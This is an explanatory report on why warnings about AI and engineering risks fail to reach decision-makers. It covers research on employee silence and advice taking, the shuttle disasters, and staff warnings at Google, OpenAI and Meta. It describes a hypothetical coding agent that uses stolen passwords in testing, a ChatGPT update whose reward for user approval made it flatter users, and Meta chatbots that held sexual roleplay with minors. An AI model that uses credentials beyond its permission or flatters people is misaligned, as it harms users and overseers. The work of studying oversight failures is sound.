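Most of these studies scored people on frequent events with clear outcomes. Such scores are almost useless for rare disasters. If Ruth's agent does no serious harm, her 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and Owen's 0.1% forecast scores 0.000001. Both are very close to zero, the perfect score, although her estimate is twenty times his. It would take about 150 similar releases without serious harm to cast doubt on Ruth's estimate, because if she were right, the chance of 149 such releases in a row would be just under 5% (0.98¹⁴⁹). No company could release that many comparable models before the technology changed.

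The 2022 tournament had the same difficulty. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that biosecurity specialists gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, while superforecasters gave 0.25%. If no such pandemic happens, both groups will score almost perfectly, so their scores won't resolve the fivefold disagreement.

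The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophe. Accurate forecasters held views across the range of opinion, so we can't tell from their track records which side was right.

The laboratory trial produced a small difference. The 15 people who best predicted its result gave a median chance of 0.18% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. When Parry and colleagues told participants the results, the median among those who answered again fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but evidently most of them thought the risk of an outbreak depended on many other things.

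Good overall accuracy, even across a very large number of forecasts, may mask errors where the stakes are highest. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* described an October 2026 analysis of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

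An AI company can still score its staff on the smaller events that a risk estimate depends on. Before the next round of testing, Ruth and Owen could each write down how many of 600 trials will involve a stolen password and what share of those the monitoring will catch. Ruth may well do better on the first question and Owen on the second. The results wouldn't prove anyone right about the 2%, but Ruth and Owen would each learn which parts of the other's estimate to take seriously.

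## Why do warnings get lost between the people who see a danger and the people who decide?

Ruth's note reached Owen, and he read it. Many warnings don't get that far, because people who see a danger often say nothing or play it down. Warnings that do arrive may still have too little effect, because most people give advice less weight than it deserves. Researchers have good evidence for both problems, but weaker evidence for the popular claim that power makes people stop listening.

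### What employees don't tell their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought was important with their bosses. A man at a nonprofit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

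About half of the 40 generally felt comfortable speaking up at work. Another quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain things, and most of them could discuss their own tasks but not broader problems with the organization. If AI companies are similar, Ruth will find it easier to report that the agent misused a password than to say that the company accepts too much risk.

The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, and most gave more than one:

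| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience, time in the job or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| A belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
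| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Official dissent programs usually promise that nobody will punish an employee for using them, but only 9 of the 40 mentioned a fear of punishment. The promise does little about labels, because colleagues can decide that Ruth is difficult without breaking any rule. Milliken and colleagues speculate that a label can then reinforce itself. People trust the troublemaker less and leave her out of discussions, so she does her job less well and loses more credibility. Ruth depends on engineers to tell her when a new version of the model is ready and what has changed. If they stop telling her, her next warning will rest on worse evidence.

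Low rank came up more often than any other reason. Morrison later worked with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan on a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence.

The interviews don't show what share of concerns go unspoken. Someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would count among the 85%. Milliken and colleagues also recruited only part-time MBA students at one university and told them the study was about speaking to superiors. The topic most commonly withheld was the competence of a colleague or boss, which is very different from a technical hazard, although an executive who wrote a weak safety argument may take criticism of it personally.

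Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 gave some evidence that their coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Managers may still assume that someone would have told them about a serious fault. Suppose six people know of a fault and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them speaks up is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶) if they decide independently, but only 30% if they talk it over and all do the same thing. Several interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

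### Why people keep quiet even when they aren't afraid

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid passing on bad news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude other motives, such as an expected punishment or an existing relationship with the recipient. People were still reluctant to pass on bad news, and Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

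People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have no boss to fear and don't know the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field test in which researchers deliberately "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders sent on more of the good-news cards than the bad-news cards, but only when the message was important. This pattern held in every city except Madrid.

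The participants may have wanted to spare a stranger's feelings. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people, in which reluctance to give bad news fit a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about looking bad. If Ruth likes Owen and knows he has promised customers the agent by Thursday, she may hesitate to warn him even though he has never punished anyone.

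People at work also follow unspoken rules. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and three further studies to examine what employees take for granted about speaking up. Even suggestions meant to help the company made people uneasy. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their explanation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A summary of their work, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five beliefs that help explain silence:

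- The boss will feel personally attached to whatever an employee criticizes.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- An employee shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- An employee shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up is bad for a career.

The belief that a warning needs solid data can delay it until it is useless, even though waiting sounds like good professional practice. Ruth saw 4 cases in 600 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%. She would need roughly four times as many trials to halve that uncertainty. With the launch on Thursday, she doesn't have the six more weeks of testing this would take at her pace.

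The rule against going over the boss's head means a warning has to pass through several people. Two managers sit between Ruth and Owen. If Ruth and both managers each have an 80% chance of passing a concern upward, about half of her concerns reach Owen (0.8³ = 51%), even though all three are fairly conscientious.

The concerns that reach Owen may have changed on the way. Milliken and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which subordinates played down bad news to their superiors. The evidence is mixed, but ambitious people and those who distrusted their boss seemed to do it most. If Ruth had put the chance of serious harm at 6%, above Owen's limit of 5%, a manager who lowered it to 4.5% would have reversed the decision. The manager might have sincerely believed that Ruth was exaggerating a little.

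### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a young Harvard researcher, joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-run nursing teams to make fewer errors, but according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best of the eight units appeared to make more than ten times as many as the worst.

In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, Edmondson recalls wondering whether the better teams were simply more open about their mistakes. To check, she had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without telling him her results or theory. He found large differences in how people treated mistakes. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses considered mistakes natural and weren't afraid to tell their manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors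 Kill* quotes a nurse in a more punitive unit who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

The number of errors on a unit's record depends on how many it makes and what share of them it reports. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 5% of them, while another makes 80 and reports 70%. The first will have 5 errors on record and the second 56, so the safer unit will appear to make about eleven times as many errors.

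Edmondson's study had only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. The better teams may have made more errors as well as reporting more. The second researcher's observations don't rule this out, but they make Edmondson's explanation more convincing than if she had thought of it alone after seeing the numbers.

The finding still makes incident counts hard to interpret. If Ruth's team reports four cases of password misuse and another team reports none from a similar model, the second model may be safer or the second team may be less willing to report. An executive who rewards low counts will get them, whether because the models are safer or because teams report less. Edmondson also found that the differences occurred at the level of small groups within a hospital rather than the whole organization. So even if an AI company's chief executive sincerely invites criticism,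 one testing team can report everything while another reports almost nothing.

### Do powerful people discount advice?

Psychologists measure advice taking by how far someone moves toward another person's answer:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose Owen first puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, then reads Ruth's estimate of 2% and raises his to 0.5%. He has moved 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points between them, which gives her estimate a weight of 0.21, where 0 would mean ignoring it and 1 would mean adopting it. Splitting the difference, a weight of 0.5, tends to work well when two people are about equally well informed, because their errors partly cancel out.

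*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies, three of which used this measure. In one, 254 adults guessed how much money was in three jars of coins. Each then spent two minutes writing about a randomly assigned topic: a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or what they had eaten recently. Afterwards they saw another person's guesses, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own.

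Participants who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, though no more accurate, and this confidence seemed to explain part of why they gave the advice less weight.

If Owen gave Ruth's 2% the weight that the powerful group gave to advice, his estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.46%. The powerless group's weight would raise it to 0.63%, and averaging the two estimates would raise it to 1.05%. Power therefore doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.46% and 1.05%, because even people who felt powerless gave advice little more than half the weight it would get in an average. An executive with a 1% risk limit would release the model at 0.46% or 0.63% but hold it back at 1.05%.

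See and colleagues also tested whether ignoring advice made people less accurate. They asked 126 students to estimate tuition at seven universities and showed them the real answers of earlier participants, which varied in quality. Students who had written about having power were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others. A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if power had no effect, so this result is suggestive at best. There is better evidence that they wasted the advice. The other students came within about $500 of the accuracy they would have reached by always averaging their own estimates with the advice, while those who had written about having power fell significantly further short.

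The link between power and advice taking was weak in real workplaces. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to start business school and asked their coworkers how open they were to advice. The correlation between power and advice taking was only −0.09, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person and whether they considered the person a good leader. Coworkers rated people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice, with a correlation of 0.57.

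Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported far larger effects and a more troubling pattern. In one of their experiments, students guessed people's weights from photographs and then saw an advisor's guesses. Some learned that their advisor had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session, others that the advisor was average. This is how often they ignored the advice completely:

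| | Average advisor | Expert advisor |
|---|---|---|
| After recalling a time they lacked power | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| After recalling a time they had power | 53.3% | 56.0% |

People made to feel powerless listened more to experts than to novices, unlike people made to feel powerful. Tost and colleagues argued that an expert threatens a powerful person's position, which makes that person competitive and more confident. In a further experiment, powerful participants who were encouraged to feel cooperative toward the advisor gave experts more weight than novices. If this is right, Ruth can't win Owen over just by showing she knows more than he does, and she may do better if he thinks of the launch as a shared problem.

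### Doubts about the experiments on power

These results need an independent check before anyone relies on them. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure and ended her employment in May 2025 after allegations of research fraud (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

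The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's collaborators who had been involved in collecting the data for each of their joint studies. It lists her for all four experiments in the advice paper. The project doesn't vet the answers, and her involvement isn't evidence that the data are false. But See and colleagues, whose team did not include her, found much smaller effects with a similar method. The gap in weight between the powerful and powerless groups was 0.09 in their coin experiment, compared with 0.49 in a coin experiment by Tost and colleagues.

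The same uncertainty affects a claim linking powerful people's behavior to their subordinates' silence. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reported that leaders who felt powerful talked more, which led their teams to communicate less and perform worse. Many Co-Authors lists Gino for all three of the paper's studies too.

To make people feel powerful, both teams had them recall a time when they had power, a method with a mixed record. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated an experiment in which such memories had greatly improved golf putting. Across their tests of motor skill, with 603 participants, they found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 in the original. In their first experiment, people who recalled having power didn't rate themselves as significantly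 more in charge of the remembered situation than people who recalled an ordinary interaction.

Putting a golf ball is very different from taking advice, and See's participants did report feeling much more powerful (6.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.5). Galinsky, a psychologist who helped develop the recall method, attributes the failures to people struggling to think of a suitable memory. In four experiments, the method's effects on confidence and other behavior shrank or even reversed when people had this difficulty. But *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that recalling an episode was less effective than an alternative at making online participants feel powerful, and that many of them disliked the task.

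Even if these experiments were perfectly reliable, they couldn't show whether Owen is overconfident when he gives Ruth's estimate little weight. Chance decided which participants felt powerful, so those participants knew no more than the others and had no good reason to ignore advice. Owen has had real power for years, and it has brought him information that Ruth lacks, so he may be discounting her estimate because he knows something about the monitoring.

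Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) compared Himalayan climbing expeditions from different countries and found that those from more hierarchical cultures had more climbers reach the summit but also more die. A plausible explanation is that hierarchy helps a group coordinate but discourages junior members from mentioning dangers. However, the researchers measured national culture rather than what anyone said on the mountain, so we can only infer that junior climbers kept quiet.

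### The night before the Challenger launch

Some warnings fail even though the people who see the danger speak up. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch of Challenger would be unusually cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later reconstructed what happened to their warning:

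1. In a conference call with NASA, the engineers argued that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the rocket's joints, which might then let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch.
2. NASA managers on the call challenged the evidence and the recommendation.
3. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. The engineers kept objecting, but four of the company's managers made the decision without them and told NASA to go ahead.
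4. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the senior officials in charge of the launch that the engineers had objected.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers' own managers overruled them, and the officials at the top received a recommendation to launch with no mention that it had been the opposite a few hours earlier. An AI company could make the same mistake if a testing team's report to Owen gave the team's final view but left out that Ruth had argued against it.

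In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had both known for years that gas was damaging the shuttle's booster seals. They had studied the damage, decided together that the risk was acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She therefore rejected the explanation that the engineers saw the danger and the managers gambled.

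The engineers' case that night was also weak by the standards everyone had been using. Their worry was justified, but they had no calculation to support it. The seals had let gas past on the coldest flight but also on a much warmer one, so the managers could reasonably ask why temperature was suddenly decisive.

On Vaughan's account, the engineers shared the managers' view for most of those years and had no warning to give, so removing fear would not have been enough. Ruth's team could come to see a danger as normal in the same way. If three earlier agents also misused a password in a few trials and nothing bad followed, someone may list the misuse under "known behavior" in the next report, and a new tester will learn that it isn't worth noting.

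Vaughan's argument also has limits. It explains how reasonable people came to accept the damage, but Thiokol's engineers recognized the danger before the launch, and the managers could still have waited for a warmer day.

### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers who saw film of the impact wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident board later identified three requests for images, none of which was fulfilled.

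Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, but the engineers had requested them informally. One engineer wrote an email protesting the decision but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command, which closely matches one of the beliefs Detert and Edmondson describe. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

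The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe. To get pictures of the damage, they first had to show that it was serious, and they needed the pictures to do that.

The engineers wanted more information, a much smaller request than grounding a shuttle. Ruth might likewise ask for a day's access to the live monitoring system to see whether it catches the stolen passwords. Owen could think her 2% estimate absurd and still agree, because a day's access is easy to grant and the result could change his decision. If he demands as much proof for that request as he would for canceling the launch, he will turn down evidence that could settle the argument.

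### How airlines taught crews to speak up

A similar problem arose between airline captains and their junior pilots. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in most of them, and in most of them another crew member failed to catch or challenge an error.

Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so skill alone doesn't easily explain why captains were flying in so many of these accidents. A more likely explanation is that pilots correct a junior colleague more readily than a senior one. A first officer who sees the captain descending too fast may hint or wait, where a captain would speak up at once. Part of the pattern may instead be because captains take over in difficult conditions.

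Airlines responded with training called crew resource management. Captains learn to ask for concerns and to explain their plans so that others can notice deviations. Junior pilots learn to raise a concern plainly and to repeat it more forcefully if nothing changes. The captain remains in command, but challenging the captain is now part of a first officer's job, so speaking up feels less out of place.

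Trained crews tend to communicate better in simulators, but the number of accidents the training has prevented is harder to establish because aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same years. Pilots also have advantages that people at AI companies lack. Their checklists define what should happen next, so a first officer can point to a specific deviation, and pilots can practice the same emergency many times.

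### Should the person who knows most decide?

Weick and Sutcliffe's principle of deference to expertise, that decisions should move to the people who know most, goes further than crew training. On American aircraft carriers, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. The normal hierarchy still applies in routine work and resumes once a danger has passed.

Critics point out that someone has to decide who the expert is, and that person is often the boss. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, and her colleagues also object that people close to one part of a system may not see how it affects the rest, so several sensible local decisions can combine into a disaster. For example, a specialist in hacking and a specialist in autonomy could each consider their half of a model's risk manageable and both miss the danger of the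 two combined.

The Challenger disaster is evidence both for and against deferring to engineers. Deferring to them the night before the launch would have saved the crew, but doing so in the preceding years would have changed little, since they too had accepted the damaged seals.

A narrower rule, like the one on the carrier, could avoid some of these problems. The sailor can stop a landing but can't order one, so a mistake delays the landing by a few minutes. A company could let Ruth delay a release by 48 hours without letting her approve or cancel it. The delay would be more disruptive than a repeated landing, and testers who used it too often would lose support for it. But Owen would have two days to investigate instead of one night, and Ruth wouldn't need to prove her case before anyone looked at it.

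### What is different at an AI company?

Thiokol's engineers could take apart used rockets and examine the seals. AI developers can examine small incidents such as Ruth's four transcripts, but they have no past catastrophes caused by their models to compare them with. This makes the demand for solid data hardest to meet for the harms that matter most. Someone who warns that a model might one day escape control has to rely on an argument, because they can't cite a rate as they could for stolen passwords.

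The lack of feedback also damages the reputations of people who give warnings. Suppose Ruth correctly says before each of five launches that there is a 10% chance of serious harm. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the launches causes serious harm. In that case, she will look like someone who raises false alarms even though all five warnings were accurate, and colleagues who call her a complainer will seem to be right.

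Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, which gives them a personal stake in the launch date. Suppose Ruth has $400,000 in shares, and her note causes a delay that lowers the share price by 0.5%. She loses $2,000, which may not bother her. But if 1,000 colleagues hold the same amount, together they lose $2 million, and they know her note caused the delay. The prospect of such losses adds to two of the fears that Milliken's interviewees described, damaging relationships and harming other people.

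Owning shares can also encourage employees to speak up. A scandal over stolen passwords could cost the company far more than a short delay, so employees who expect such a scandal have a financial reason to prevent it. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls mostly on outsiders or appears only after the employees have sold their shares.

Shares also make it harder to voice disagreements about risk tolerance. *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, includes among its unsayable remarks a complaint that bosses get most of the credit and all the bonus money. Ruth would be saying something similar if she told Owen that he accepts a 5% risk because of his stock. She can use her logs to dispute his estimate of the risk, but she may have to question his motives to argue that he should accept less of it.

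In other respects, AI companies should find it easier to hear warnings. Many of their employees joined because they were worried about AI, so a warning is less likely to seem out of place than it would at a bank. Anthropic asks staff to look for gaps in its risk assessments, so Ruth has a reason to write that doesn't depend on her courage.

A company can also measure some of the warnings its executives miss. It could count how many of the concerns in testers' working notes from the last five launches appeared in the reports that executives read. If the notes contain forty serious concerns and the reports contain nine, the company should ask who removed the other thirty-one and why. Some of those concerns will have had good answers. The count will miss concerns that nobody wrote down, so the company would also need to ask testers privately, as Milliken and colleagues did, what they had decided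 not to mention.

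## What happened when AI company staff gave warnings?

There are five well-documented public cases in which staff at Google, OpenAI or Meta warned against a decision and their superiors went ahead anyway. In three, later events showed that the staff were right about something important. Reporters rarely hear about warnings of harm that never happened, so these cases don't show that overruled staff are usually right.

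### When does a warning count as vindicated?

A warning is vindicated if the specific harm it predicted occurs, or if later events lead the company to follow the warning's advice. The first condition requires a prediction that can be checked. A warning that the coding agent will use stolen passwords on customers' systems within a year can be checked, but if a warning says only that something could go wrong, almost any bad news will seem to confirm it.

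The second condition covers warnings in which staff gave advice, such as a plea for more testing, without predicting a particular harm. It is weaker evidence because a company may reverse itself just to end a scandal, rather than because it learned that its staff were right.

A warning that meets neither condition may still be correct, because an event with a 2% chance usually doesn't happen even when the estimate is exactly right. The decision may also have been reasonable even if the warning is vindicated. For example, if Ruth's agent does cause serious harm, Owen may have been unlucky.

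### Google's reviewers and Bard, 2023

Google asked employees to try Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, shortly before opening it to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

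In March, members of the team that checked products against Google's AI principles warned more formally, in a risk evaluation, that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the team's boss, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

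In the statement that Bloomberg quoted, Gennai mentioned passing on the risks but didn't mention passing on the reviewers' conclusion that Bard wasn't ready. If she left that conclusion out, the senior leaders were in much the same position as the NASA officials who never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected to launching Challenger. If she included it, the senior leaders knowingly overruled the reviewers.

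Google's leaders were responding to competition. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by December they had declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Gennai told her group that month that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. Because Google had raised its risk tolerance, its leaders could have agreed with everything the reviewers said about Bard's faults and still launched it.

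Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The testers were right that Bard made things up. Google lost nearly $100 billion in market value in a day in February after news spread of a factual error in its promotional video for Bard, according to TechYes' *Google rushed bard announcement report*. That was before the reviewers submitted their evaluation, so it doesn't confirm their warning. They predicted harm to users, which remains unproven because Bloomberg did not identify anyone who was hurt by following Bard's advice.

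### The rushed tests of GPT-4o, 2024

OpenAI planned to unveil its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that the company's safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for a delay, but she told them the date could not change.

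Three people told the Washington Post that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

The company's account was less alarming. A member of its Preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, although it was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed them beforehand and had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April, Murati and other leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything worrying, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let the company act on a bad result without canceling the event, but it could not help with a danger that the testers had no time to find.

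After GPT-4o's launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", and its rules barred the release of any model rated "high". The company replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests. In August, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three categories of risk "low".

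OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, since people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot are unlikely to report it. But the researcher's results are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the tests were flawed. If OpenAI is right, this later, more specific warning was mistaken, though the original one about rushed testing may still have been reasonable.

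The safety teams had not predicted a particular harm, and the employees who complained about the timing had expected GPT-4o to pass, so their warning could be vindicated only if OpenAI took their advice. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but there is little sign that it did. Four months after the launch, Kahn and colleagues found that Altman had pushed to release the next model, o1, almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, over the objections of many of Murati's teams. In 2025 Windows Central relayed speculation that testers would have less than a week to check another model, o3, and quoted a complaint that the hurry was "a recipe for disaster".

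### The update that felt "off", 2025

OpenAI's Model Behavior team is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Before an update goes out, experienced staff talk with the new model and judge whether it behaves well, which the company calls a "vibe check". In April 2025 the team tried a version of GPT-4o known internally as HH. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to a team member, the team found HH "off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise was over the top. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

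Almost all the other evidence favored HH. It did well on OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and these results, and launched the model because users had liked it.

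OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also measured user approval, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on it. The good results were therefore weak evidence against the testers who said the model was trying too hard to please.

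OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that impressions like the testers' could block future releases even when the measurements looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its pre-launch review. The warning counts as vindicated under the second condition because the company changed its rules as a direct result.

Accounts differ on whether the testers also predicted the specific harm. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees who described the Slack channel remembered a discussion of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in the channel but decision-makers heard only that the model felt slightly off.

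The testers shouldn't get credit for foreseeing everything that went wrong with ChatGPT that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days. Altman acknowledged that more than one recent update had been too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of them.

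It is also easier to see in hindsight that the testers deserved more weight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that odd-seeming models are common and hard to diagnose. How much weight a hunch deserves depends on how often testers have one about a good update. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers say "it feels off" about 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones:

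bad updates flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9

good updates flagged: 90 × 0.3 = 27

chance that a flagged update is bad: 9 ÷ 36 = 25%

The company should then hold back a flagged update if the harm from a bad release would be more than four times the benefit of releasing on time. If the testers flagged only 5% of good updates, a flagged update would have a 67% chance of being bad, and the company should hold it back even if the harm would be only twice the benefit. OpenAI did not include its testers' false alarm rate in its explanation of the episode, and it would need to know that rate before deciding how far to trust them.

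### Meta's safety staff and romantic chatbots

Senior staff at Meta raised concerns about romantic and sexual conversations with its AI chatbots. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that the company should not let adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of Meta's AI companions, and he wrote of an "inevitable societal backlash". Their messages became public because New Mexico sued Meta and obtained them as evidence. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, describes the messages.

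Other staff asked for controls to let parents turn off the chatbots. Two employees wrote in March 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected the idea. According to the summary of a meeting a few weeks earlier, he wanted to emphasize choice and "non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than his staff had proposed. In another report, quoted by Common Dreams, Reuters said he had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on AI companions. Meta declined to comment on that report.

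Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited in its filing, so this evidence is secondhand. Some of it also supports him. One employee relayed his view that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to have romances with underage characters. He apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis on that last point. Meta's spokesman cited these instructions and accused the state of cherry-picking.

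In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualized underage characters on Meta's platforms and chatbots that would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. According to Nusca (2025), staff in several departments had raised concerns about this, and Meta changed the chatbots after the article appeared. In August, Dawn carried a Reuters report that Meta's written rules had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025).

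Meta said that this passage was an error. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey pointed out that its legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. Some of the people whose job was to object seem to have signed off, so the dispute was not simply between worried staff and an indifferent executive.

In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version, which went further than the parental controls its staff had asked for two years earlier. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that in August the judge ordered the company to restrict its chatbots, adopt other safety measures and pay a $567 million fine. Meta plans to appeal. The case was mainly about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, so the fine is a poor measure of how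 right the chatbot warnings were.

This is the clearest vindication of the five. The backlash Clegg predicted came, the chatbots behaved as the safety staff had feared, and Meta later adopted stricter limits. Clegg, Davis and Sinha had both high rank and relevant expertise, but these evidently did not give them enough authority to change what Meta released.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

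The fifth warning was more about a dangerous user than a dangerous model. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged an account whose owner had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the user might commit real violence and urged leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

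On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a school, according to DW (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. A spokeswoman said the account had not met the company's criteria for a report, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI also weighed users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

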